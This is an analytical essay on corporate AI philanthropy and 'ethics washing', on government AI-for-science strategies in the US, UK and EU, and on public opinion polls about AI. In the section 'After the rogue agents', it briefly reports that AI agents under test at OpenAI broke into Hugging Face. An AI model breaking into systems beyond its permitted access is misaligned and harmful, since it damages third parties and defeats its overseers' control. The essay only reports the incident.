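Critics of technology companies use the term "ethics washing", modelled on "greenwashing", for ethical commitments that a company displays instead of changing its business, often in the hope of keeping regulators away. The charge is easy to make and hard to answer, since a company that responds to criticism by behaving better will look much like one that responds by advertising. Four questions help:

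- Timing: did the programme start when the company needed good news?
- Money: how much does it cost, compared with the company's main business and its advertising?
- Independence: does anyone outside the company's control judge the results?
- Persistence: does the work continue once the press has lost interest?

A company might give a small sum at a convenient moment and still do it sincerely, so the size or timing of a gift doesn't prove much on its own.

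### Google after Project Maven

The timing of Google's AI for Social Good launch makes it look like reputation management. Earlier in 2018, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company's AI helped analyse drone footage. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October, three weeks before the launch, it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large military cloud contract.

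Detrick's (2018) headline, *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million*, linked the funding to Google's difficulties that year. AI Business (2018) also mentioned the JEDI withdrawal, and reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, presented the competition as accompanying the new principles.

But most of the work was older than the scandal. *Google Launches “AI for Social Good” Program* (Wright, 2018) quotes Dean's announcement that Google had spent "the past few years" on projects such as forecasting floods, protecting whales and predicting famine, and was now "unifying these efforts". Google also had a rival to consider, because Microsoft had started AI for Earth the year before. Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink of Google.org, the company's charitable arm, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2018) that the competition was "a next page" in its long-standing work on technology for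 social problems. She had an interest in presenting it that way, but Dean's list of projects supports her.

Timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. A company as large as Google has some controversy in most years, so almost any programme it launches will come soon after one. It would be stronger evidence if Google gave much more in bad years than in quiet ones.

Google does poorly when judged by how much it spent. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $137 billion in 2018, so $25 million was roughly an hour and a half of revenue. Alphabet spent around 250 times as much on advertising and promotion that year.

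Google also does poorly on independence. It chose the winners, coached them and wrote the report on the competition. Most of the report analyses the applications, which is useful to other charities, but it has no chapter on what the 20 winners achieved. They may have had too little time to achieve much.

Google's AI-for-good programme does better on persistence. Google still forecasts floods, now in more than 100 countries. The flood project began before the publicity, so the Maven protest can't explain it. The protest may well have influenced when and how grandly Google announced its good works, but it is a poor explanation of why Google did them.

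### Microsoft's climate grants and its oil customers

AI for Earth did not follow an obvious scandal, and Microsoft's *Announcing AI for Earth* gave a sensible reason for it: many researchers and campaign groups could not afford the latest tools. But Microsoft's work for other customers fits awkwardly with the programme. In February 2019 ExxonMobil announced that it would use Microsoft's cloud and AI tools in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, and said they could help raise output there by up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day.

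Burning that much oil would release very roughly 6 to 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Some of that oil would have replaced oil that other companies would have sold, so the net increase would be smaller. Nobody knows how much carbon AI for Earth's grants saved, but they averaged $10 million a year in total, and it would be surprising if they offset much of the increase.

This makes AI for Earth poor evidence of how Microsoft behaves when the climate and its revenue conflict. It doesn't show that Microsoft invented the programme as cover, because the programme came first and different parts of a large company serve different customers.

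Free credits also have a simpler commercial purpose. A credit costs the company less than its face value, and a scientist who builds a project on Microsoft's cloud or Anthropic's models may start paying when the credits run out. Software companies have long given students free products for the same reason. This is ordinary marketing, and researchers who need the tools may welcome it.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

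OpenAI needed to reassure people when it made its pledge, although the pledge did not follow a scandal. Taylor announced the money in the same post in which he announced that OpenAI had completed a restructuring that made it easier for investors to profit from the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent nearly a year negotiating the terms of the restructuring, and a coalition that now has more than 60 organisations had campaigned to protect the charity's assets.

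The community fund came from the recommendations of an advisory group that OpenAI convened while considering its new structure, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

The restructuring also explains why the giving could grow at all. The non-profit began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By the end of the year it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation. The table compares its giving with that stake:

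| Amount | Sum | Share of the $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Two health programmes announced in April and September 2026 | At least $225 million | 0.13% |
| Grants for all purposes approved in about eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| What a 5% yearly payout would come to | $8.4 billion | 5% |
| The pledge, with no deadline | $25 billion | 15% |

US law requires most large foundations to pay out 5% of their assets each year. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's first grants to community groups "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

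Howard made that complaint in January, before the giving sped up. In March 2026 the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over the next year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). By early December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times story. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* attributes these figures to the Foundation's tax filing, but the filing stops at the end of 2025 and can't be the source. The figures probably came from the Foundation itself.

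If they are correct, OpenAI has kept this dated promise better than Isomorphic Labs has kept its own on clinical trials. The amount is still small compared with OpenAI's spending. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more in cash this year than it takes in, about 45 times what the Foundation approved. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take more than 25 years, because part of each billion goes to other causes.

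For now, the Foundation has a fair excuse for not paying out 5%. Most of its stake has not been turned into cash, and it would have to sell about $8 billion of shares in a company that is not yet listed.

The OpenAI Foundation is weakest on independence. In January 2026 it shared all but one of its board members with the company. Catherine Bracy, who runs the non-profit TechEquity, called it "a glorified corporate social responsibility program, whether they're spending $50 million or $50 billion". Critics say the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also controls a very profitable company, has a fully independent board. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but one new member does not settle whether it is independent.

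Some critics also call OpenAI's $2 million programme for research on AI's harms "grantwashing". They argue that researchers who take the money may be slower to criticise the company, and that the sum is too small to deal with the largest risks.

### What the health grants pay for

The choice of projects is the best evidence in the Foundation's favour. In *AI for Alzheimer's* (April 2026), Jacob Trefethen announced more than $100 million for six research institutions. One aim is to test old treatments whose patents have expired, such as the shingles vaccine and a form of lithium, against Alzheimer's disease. Drug companies have little reason to pay for such trials, and OpenAI can't sell the results.

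Five months later, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million for open datasets. One grant supports CTD Commons, which will try to obtain the regulatory files of failed drugs and publish them so that other teams can learn from the failures. A company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to fund the release of old regulatory files.

ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports that the University of North Carolina's cancer centre confirmed its share is $40 million. The centre is working on vaccines made for individual cancer patients. Doctors now have to predict from a tumour's genes which markers appear on its surface, but the centre will measure those markers directly across hundreds of tumours, along with how strongly patients' immune systems react to them.

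These grants also fit the other evidence on AI and medicine. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining breakthroughs to need new data as well as better models, and they cite AlphaFold 2 as the example to follow. One grant will fund new data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, then blind competitions like CASP to test whether AI can predict this. Outsiders will be able to check the results, which they could not do with Google's competition.

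OpenAI may gain from better data, which would make the models it sells to life scientists more useful. But rivals can use open data too.

### Do mixed motives matter?

Patients who recover have no reason to care why someone funded the research. Even Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort*, which flatly denies that AI will cure all diseases, calls the Alzheimer's grants a "powerful and potentially huge gesture", partly because they pay people to do research.

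AlphaFold is the strongest documented example of a gift that helped both sides. DeepMind gained prestige and an argument for AGI by giving away its predictions, and Alphabet built a drug company on the technology. Biologists got the structures for free, and Hill and Stein found that research then moved towards neglected proteins. The Innovation Growth Lab's study is less independent because DeepMind funded it. Even if DeepMind's motives were impure, science would have been worse off had it kept the predictions secret.

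Motives matter more when a company asks for trust. Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more its non-profit will have to spend on philanthropy. This is a financial version of the compensation argument, because anyone who wants to slow OpenAI down now has to consider that doing so may also reduce funding for Alzheimer's research. Yet the grants would be just as useful if OpenAI gave up on AGI and sold only chatbots, and they do nothing to make a general system safer unless the money goes to safety.

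The grants don't seem to have silenced OpenAI's critics so far. PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, belongs to the coalition that has challenged OpenAI. The Foundation gave it $450,000 for general support, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. PICO's director said it would stay in the coalition and keep asking the Foundation to give more. OpenAI deserves some credit for funding a critic.

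### What public records can show about intent

A charity's tax filings record how much it gave and to whom, but they appear late and leave out a lot. The filing that revealed the $167 billion came out in December 2026 and covers 2025, so official figures for this year's health grants may not appear until late 2027.

The filings can also mislead. OpenAI's non-profit reported $51 million in expenses in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, the year it created its for-profit arm. Much of the research spending presumably moved to the new company, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the charity lost interest in its mission. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are poorly suited to judging whether OpenAI serves its mission. He thinks it matters just as much whether the product itself serves humanity.

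Private messages would be better evidence of intent, and lawsuits sometimes make them public. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the internal communications of several non-profits that had criticised it, looking for ties to him. Robert Ross, who served on OpenAI's advisory group, called the subpoenas "distressing". He also said that inside the company "you can see there's this epic struggle between mission and profit", which is about as close to inside testimony as the public has.

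OpenAI's behaviour may soon give outsiders a clearer test. Inside Philanthropy reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public. Once it is listed, the Foundation should find it much easier to sell its shares, subject to any limits on when it can do so. If it still gives away well under 1% of its assets each year after that, it will no longer be able to blame the difficulty of selling shares in a private company.

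## How do governments use AI for science to justify their AI policies?

Governments also use scientific breakthroughs to win support for AI. In the second half of 2025, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all published plans for AI in science, promising new drugs and clean energy, much as companies do. Each also wants to stay ahead of other countries. Unlike companies, governments can spend public money on AI and change the rules developers must follow.

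### What the governments promise

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) treats AI mainly as a race that the United States must win. The three officials who signed its introduction write that AI will enable Americans to "manufacture new drugs, and develop new methods to harness energy", and that breakthroughs in medicine and other fields will raise everyone's standard of living.

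The plan's section on science mentions AI systems that model protein structures and then, in the next sentence, "increasingly powerful general-purpose models" that "show promise" in forming hypotheses and designing experiments. A reader could easily take the second kind of system for an improved version of the first. But the plan does recommend automated laboratories and more public datasets, on the grounds that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments.

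In November, President Trump went further, calling for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in his executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, robotic laboratories and scientific data on one platform. Researchers would use it to train large models for particular scientific fields and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

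Trump's reasons for his AI policies include faster discovery, national security, "energy dominance" and a better return on public research spending. The balance between them is clearer in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of 33 national challenges drawn up by more than 15 agencies. Nine challenges concern security threats, including one on designing weapon components, and four concern health.

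One of the health challenges is to halve, within ten years, the time it takes to bring a new drug to patients. Even instant discovery would not halve the usual timetable, so the government can't meet this target for new molecules unless the later stages get faster too. The challenge also covers old drugs that might treat other diseases, and the government has a better chance with these because researchers already know a good deal about their safety.

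The order gave the department until 21 August 2026 to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. The energy secretary's first annual report to the President, covering measurable scientific advances among other things, was due on 24 November 2026. The order does not require anyone to publish the report.

The UK government made a more careful case, but its *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) still promises a lot, including a first "mission" to develop "trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030". The stages before human trials now take roughly four to seven years. The mission statement doesn't specify when the 100 days begin or which diseases it covers, so the government could claim success with one convenient drug.

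But the strategy also gives an unusually frank official account of why AlphaFold worked. It calls AlphaFold "a singular achievement" and explains that materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no equivalent because they lack a resource like the Protein Data Bank. Critics of the science case make a similar argument. The government has responded by putting £8 million into OpenBind, a project to measure how drugs attach to proteins, which is where structure prediction has helped least. It also plans to collect the results of failed experiments and support new blind tests modelled on CASP.

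The ministers distinguish "general-purpose and specialist" tools and want Britain to have both. They describe AI that automates scientific discovery as "several steps away".

The European Commission justifies its AI policies by pointing to discovery, jobs, growth and "technological leadership". It states in its factsheet *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) that AI is making research "more original and creative", but the title of the source it cites, *Promises or perils for creativity?*, suggests a less settled answer.

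The EU's main new body is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that pools data, computing power and researchers. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 and gave examples ranging from cancer treatment to environmental problems. LaLIST (2025) reports that RAISE aims to improve research on AI itself and increase the use of AI in other sciences.

China's State Council put science and technology first among the six areas of its "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025. It wants scientists to build and use large models designed for science.

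| Programme | New money | Computing | Companies | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | None in the order | Federal supercomputers and cloud services | 24 organisations signed agreements, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Models for particular sciences, and AI agents |
| UK AI for Science Strategy | Up to £137 million | Up to 80% of the national AI supercomputers for two weeks, for projects serving a mission | Names Isomorphic Labs and several start-ups as British strengths | Both, and says so |
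| UK agreement with Google DeepMind | None | None | Google DeepMind | Both, in one package |
| EU RAISE pilot | €107 million | €600 million for access to planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres | Open to private partners | Both, with specialised work on materials first |

### Promises and research budgets

The Department of Energy said the Genesis Mission would "double the productivity and impact" of American research. Two months before releasing its AI Action Plan, the White House asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, and that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by about 40%. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objects that the plan relies on the NSF to lead new AI laboratories and run testbeds while the administration is "gutting" the agency.

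Congress refused most of the cuts. In early 2026 it gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, around 3% less than the year before, and slightly raised the NIH's budget. Korpan's word therefore describes what the administration wanted better than what happened, although the NSF did cancel many existing grants in 2025.

The proposal for the NIH is harder to reconcile with the promise of faster cures. The NIH pays for much of the research that finds new drug targets and produces data for training AI models. In the order, Trump presented AI as a way to get more from federal research, including datasets that took decades of public spending to build. He did not argue that the government could spend less on scientists if AI doubled their productivity.

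Britain is adding £137 million, which is small relative to the problem it has identified. If other sciences lack an AlphaFold because they have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, someone has to build those archives. Recreating the Protein Data Bank would cost about $17 billion, and the £137 million would cover roughly 1% of that. Simulations and robotic laboratories may produce data much more cheaply, which is presumably why the strategy emphasizes them so heavily.

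The wider AI budget is larger than this sum. In February 2026 UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, published an AI strategy backed by £1.6 billion over four years. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* calls this the funder's biggest single area of investment. Later in 2026 the government dissolved the department that had written the AI for Science Strategy and split its duties among three others, which may make it harder to tell who is responsible for the 2030 target.

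The EU has moved slowly. The Commission said it would double yearly spending on AI from its Horizon Europe research programme to more than €3 billion, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. But in June 2026 RAISE, its scheme for AI-driven research, was still a pilot, and the Commission was still recruiting its academic advisory board. The first funding call for networks of laboratories was for materials science, a specialised use.

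### How companies and governments share the argument

The UK strategy states that AI systems that run experiments "could transform scientific productivity and progress". The footnote to that sentence cites an essay by Google DeepMind, which sells and promotes such systems. Most of the other footnotes cite universities, public bodies or journal articles, but ministers relied on an interested party for this central claim. Google has also used its consultants' estimate of AI's climate savings in policy proposals to the EU.

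Think tanks and trade bodies also make this argument. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* urged the British government to write a "detailed and actionable plan" for AI in science. After the government published one, the industry group techUK told its members in *UK government launches AI for Science Strategy* that the plan contained "significant opportunities for the AI sector".

Three weeks after the strategy, the government and Google DeepMind announced a partnership. The UK government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, and a post by Google DeepMind (2025) both describe the company's tools as a kind of microscope that lets researchers tackle "problems of unprecedented complexity and scale". Partners often agree on wording for a joint announcement, but a reader who saw the claim in both places might think the two parties had reached it separately.

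Both announcements used AlphaFold as their example. The agreement itself, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), covers much more:

- British scientists get priority access to science tools. These include specialised systems for genetics and weather, and the "AI co-scientist", which is built on Gemini.
- Google DeepMind will explore a version of Gemini for government departments and try to develop another based on England's national curriculum.
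- The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, gets priority access to the company's frontier models.

The company also promised to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to look for new materials, especially superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Gemini is to be part of the laboratory from the start.

AlphaFold's success is a reason to give biologists the genetics tool, but it is weak evidence that Gemini belongs in a tax office or a classroom. The government should judge those uses on evidence about those settings. Apart from any cures, the agreement helps the public by giving official testers a closer look at models that could be dangerous. It is voluntary and non-binding, lasts three years, involves no money and gives Google DeepMind no advantage in bidding for contracts.

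In May 2026 the British government bought a stake in Isomorphic Labs through Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund it had launched the month before. The government's announcement, *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, calling Isomorphic's work "AI at its very best". The fund does not disclose the sum but says its usual stake is £1 million to £10 million. Even £10 million would have been less than 1% of the $2.1 billion Isomorphic raised in that round.

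Isomorphic could easily have raised that much elsewhere, so the investment was probably worth more to the company as an endorsement than as money. In return, ministers could say that a famous company was developing its medicines in Britain. The fund also offers Isomorphic help with visas and access to public supercomputers, which other researchers want as well. In August Sovereign AI (2026) described the company as "designing medicines that would otherwise never be made", although no patient was known to have taken one. The fund invested again in November, when Isomorphic raised $5 billion.

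American officials have also used AI for science to support their policies. When the Department of Energy announced its agreements with 24 organisations, its Brookhaven National Laboratory republished a Google DeepMind post in which Kohli and Lue recall that Brookhaven helped found the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold depended on that archive, so it became an argument for giving Google DeepMind a role in the next public programme. The argument is reasonable, since the company has shown that it can make good use of public data, but it doesn't settle what the public should get in exchange. The Genesis order requires the energy secretary to write rules on who will own discoveries made with federal data, and those rules may matter more to taxpayers than the choice of partners.

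### Does the science case protect companies from regulation?

Some critics think that governments' enthusiasm for AI's promises lets companies escape scrutiny. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, warns that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it". He is writing about promises of AGI in general. Government documents vary in whether they use science in particular to justify lighter rules.

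The Action Plan supports the critics most, because its proposals would benefit even companies that have never worked on a drug. Two paragraphs after promising new drugs, the plan calls for the government to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Its first policy section tells agencies to consider withholding AI funds from states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. It also orders a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, began under President Biden, to check whether they "unduly burden AI innovation".

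Yet that section defends deregulation by appealing to American leadership, without mentioning medicine or science. Later, the officials admit that people poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced models, and recommend research on controlling and testing them. The science case makes the whole plan more attractive, but the argument against regulation doesn't depend on it.

The Genesis order gives the critics less support, because it doesn't exempt anyone from AI rules and it requires outside partners to follow strict security and data controls. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes that the technology industry had been preparing for an order against state AI laws when Trump issued this one. He signed the order against state laws in December. No document shows that he deliberately issued the more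 popular order first.

In Britain, neither the strategy nor the agreement with Google DeepMind promises lighter regulation of AI companies. The more likely danger is that the government will gradually become reluctant to confront a company that it relies on for laboratory tools, office software and access to frontier models, and whose sister company it partly owns. The relationship is worth watching, but there is no evidence so far that it has changed a government decision.

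The EU is the clearest counterexample, because it argues that AI will advance science while enforcing the strictest AI law of the three. Its AI Act exempts systems and models that developers build solely for scientific research. A protein predictor made for biologists can qualify, but a chatbot sold to the public can't, even if it also proves theorems. American officials who wanted to protect drug discovery from onerous rules could have proposed the same exemption.

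## Does the public support AI for science more than general-purpose AI?

Governments and companies that promise cures seem to assume voters will like the idea, and voters mostly do. In a 2025 survey, Americans were much keener on AI developing medicines than on AI giving personal advice, and British surveys have found support for using AI to detect cancer. Yet most Americans in another 2025 poll wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built. Many people who think curing disease is a good reason to build advanced AI don't want companies to build it yet.

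### Medicines, chatbots and other uses

The most careful US survey is from Pew Research Center (2025), which takes no policy positions. On 9–15 June 2025 it asked 5,023 US adults how much of a role AI should play in various areas, with about half the sample answering each item. For developing new medicines, 31% wanted AI to play a big role, 35% a small one and 18% none. For mental health support, which many people now seek from chatbots, 11% wanted a big role, 34% a small one and 36% none. Only 11% wanted AI to play any role in advising people about their faith in God.

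Americans support AI for developing medicines much more than for giving personal advice, but this support isn't limited to science. Pew found that 66% wanted AI to play some role in developing medicines, compared with 70% for searching for financial crimes and 74% for forecasting the weather. Americans seem to like AI that sifts data for a clear purpose. Pew also didn't specify a kind of AI, so someone who approved of AI-developed medicines may have been thinking of AlphaFold, a chatbot or no particular system.

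Cures are also less prominent in people's minds than company leaders might hope. Pew asked some of the people who rated AI's benefits to society as high to explain why in their own words. Of these, 41% gave efficiency as the main reason, and only 13% named health, medicine or scientific research. Only a quarter of adults rated the benefits as high, so the people who did so because of health, medicine or research make up about 3% of adults.

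For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 about eight uses of AI. Six of these had also been in their survey two years earlier, and for three of the six, people still thought the benefits outweighed their concerns. One was assessing cancer risk from a scan, but the other two, facial recognition in policing and predicting whether someone will repay a loan, have nothing to do with science. Even for cancer scans, 64% worried that professionals would rely on the technology instead of their own judgement.

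An earlier wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* included an experiment in which people chose between two uses of AI, each with its own risks and benefits. The AI's purpose generally influenced their choices more than the risks or benefits did. They were especially positive about using AI to detect cancer and averse to using it to mark homework. If people judge AI mainly by its purpose, AGI is at a disadvantage because it has no particular purpose.

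### Inventing a drug and treating a patient

People are more cautious about AI in their own care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted on 22–28 June 2026, in which 47% thought AI would make the relationship between patients and doctors worse and 10% thought it would improve it. In the same survey, 60% were uncomfortable with doctors using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* adds that 37% expected AI to improve health outcomes, while nearly as many thought it could reduce the quality of care.

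More than half of respondents accepted AI analysing scans and test results if a professional supervised it. They may want supervision even if it reduces accuracy. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that most Americans would want a person involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate.

These answers fit Aguirre's tool AI, which people keep under their control, better than Amodei's "country of geniuses", which would work on its own for weeks. Pollsters haven't asked whether people would accept an unsupervised AI scientist that worked only in the laboratory and had no contact with patients.

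### AGI and superintelligence

The most detailed poll on AGI comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled people across a wide range of tasks. This is close to most definitions of AGI. Later they read about "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

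Among respondents, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 8% thought it was a bad one. For superhuman AI, 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason, and 58% thought the same of "ending disease, aging, and death". The last figure may be lower partly because some people don't want to end death.

The pollster also asked on what terms companies should develop each kind of AI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the answers for expert-level AI, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split for superhuman AI. The table puts them beside the other surveys:

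| What people judged | Survey | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI developing new medicines | Pew Research Center, US, June 2025, 2,505 people | Big role 31%, small role 35%, no role 18% |
| AI giving mental health support | Pew Research Center, US, June 2025, 2,518 people | Big role 11%, small role 34%, no role 36% |
| Chatbots for finding answers and recommendations | Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, October to November 2024, 3,513 people | 67% have used them for this or are open to it |
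| Doctors using AI for diagnosis and treatment | Pasquini, US, June 2026, 3,488 people | Comfortable 30%, uncomfortable 60% |
| Expert-level AI | Future of Life Institute, US, September to October 2025, 2,000 people | Never 17%, only once proven safe 40%, as quickly as possible 5% |
| Superhuman AI | Future of Life Institute, same survey | Never 30%, only once proven safe 34%, as quickly as possible 5% |

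If 83% think curing diseases is a good reason to build expert-level AI, and 57% want it never built or built only after someone proves it safe, at least 40% of the sample must hold both views (83 + 57 − 100). These people accept the science case's premise but reject its conclusion. Respondents had also just read a short version of the science case, because the description of expert-level AI listed original scientific research as its first ability.

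The 83% is a weak measure of enthusiasm, though. It is hard to call curing diseases a bad reason, and respondents could call it a good one without expecting AI to do it.

### Wording, sponsors and knowledge

The surveys in the table asked different questions, so their results don't form a single scale of popularity. Pew asked what AI should do, the British institutes asked what people would use, and the Future of Life Institute asked when companies should be allowed to build superhuman AI. The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who want superhuman AI never built with those who want it proven safe first, who don't necessarily oppose building it. About three-quarters of the same sample wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, and wanting new drugs tested doesn't mean opposing medicine.

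The sponsor also matters, because the Future of Life Institute released the poll alongside a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Transformer reported this and disclosed that the institute gives money to its publisher. The questionnaire was fairly balanced in describing both the enormous benefits supporters expect and the extreme risks critics warn of. But it also included the claim that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which is alarming and disputed. The reported share of people happy with development of expert-level AI under current conditions also differs within the results, from just under one in ten in the summary to 17% on a later page.

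An older poll points the same way, but it has a similar weakness because its sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, also wants tighter control of AI. In September 2023, 63% of 1,118 American voters told YouGov that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

Mildly worded questions get less extreme answers. *Americans' Support for AI Development* describes a daily survey that began in April 2024 and reached 4,067 people in about a year. Support for "further development" of AI, with no mention of AGI, was modestly positive and rose over the year. Small changes in wording may matter less. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about a six-month pause in some AI development, 58% supported the pause when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included an argument in favour, and 60% when it included arguments on both sides.

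Most people know little about AGI, but teaching them more might not settle whether they support building it, because knowledge seems to make the arguments on both sides more persuasive. The Future of Life Institute tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among the best scorers, 91% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 68% of the worst scorers. The best scorers were also more likely to call possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, by 79% to 48%.

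People can also approve of a use of AI without trusting the company behind it. In the same poll, technology companies came fourth among the bodies people wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, behind scientific organisations and government regulators. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general or climate scientists, and that these views did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025. In organisational sociology's terms, people may grant moral legitimacy to AI that cures diseases but not to the companies developing it.

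### After the rogue agents

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Polls taken afterwards show a good deal of alarm, but it is less clear that the incident caused it.

In September, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew had found almost the same share saying "too fast", 63%, earlier in the year (Good Faith Media, *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*). But 16% of Pew's respondents chose none of the three answers, while almost everyone in the later poll chose one. Among those who chose, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in the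 later one. The drop probably reflects the format of the questions rather than growing comfort with AI, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that the incident changed many minds.

The prospect of scientific breakthroughs may influence what people want done about their worries over AI. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet very few wanted to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) attributes this to hope for medical and scientific breakthroughs and the belief that the US must stay ahead of China. That appears to be the pollsters' interpretation of separate answers, so it is unclear which reason matters more. If they are right, the promise of cures makes people less willing to ban AI but doesn't make them want it sooner.

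By October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

### Experts and other countries

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public, both in medicine and in general. Pew Research Center's *美国公众和AI专家如何看待人工智能* (2025, cited by its Chinese title) compares a 2024 survey of 1,013 American AI experts with results for the public. In it, 84% of the experts and 44% of the public said AI would have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. For the effect on the United States as a whole, the figures were 56% and 17%. Both groups were nearly 30 points more positive about medical care than about the country as a whole, and the gap between experts and the public was about 40 points on both questions.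 Experts know more about AI, but many of them also make a living from it.

Comparisons between countries are much cruder. In 2025, half of Americans said that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. This doesn't directly measure attitudes to AI in science. The British and American surveys both show support for some medical uses of AI, but their questions differ too much to show which public supports medical AI more.

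### Do promises of scientific progress change minds?

Scientific progress is at least a more popular argument for AI than most. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six states, and showed them quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes federal limits on state AI laws. The most popular statement in favour of AI was Sam Altman's, which said that faster scientific progress and higher productivity would bring enormous gains in quality of life; 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation split people almost evenly, by 32% to 31%. But 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people, more than agreed with any statement in favour of AI.

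People who agree with a quotation may already have held that view, so it takes an experiment to detect a change of mind. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), some Americans read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither. The one-point difference between the hopeful sentence and no sentence could easily be chance.

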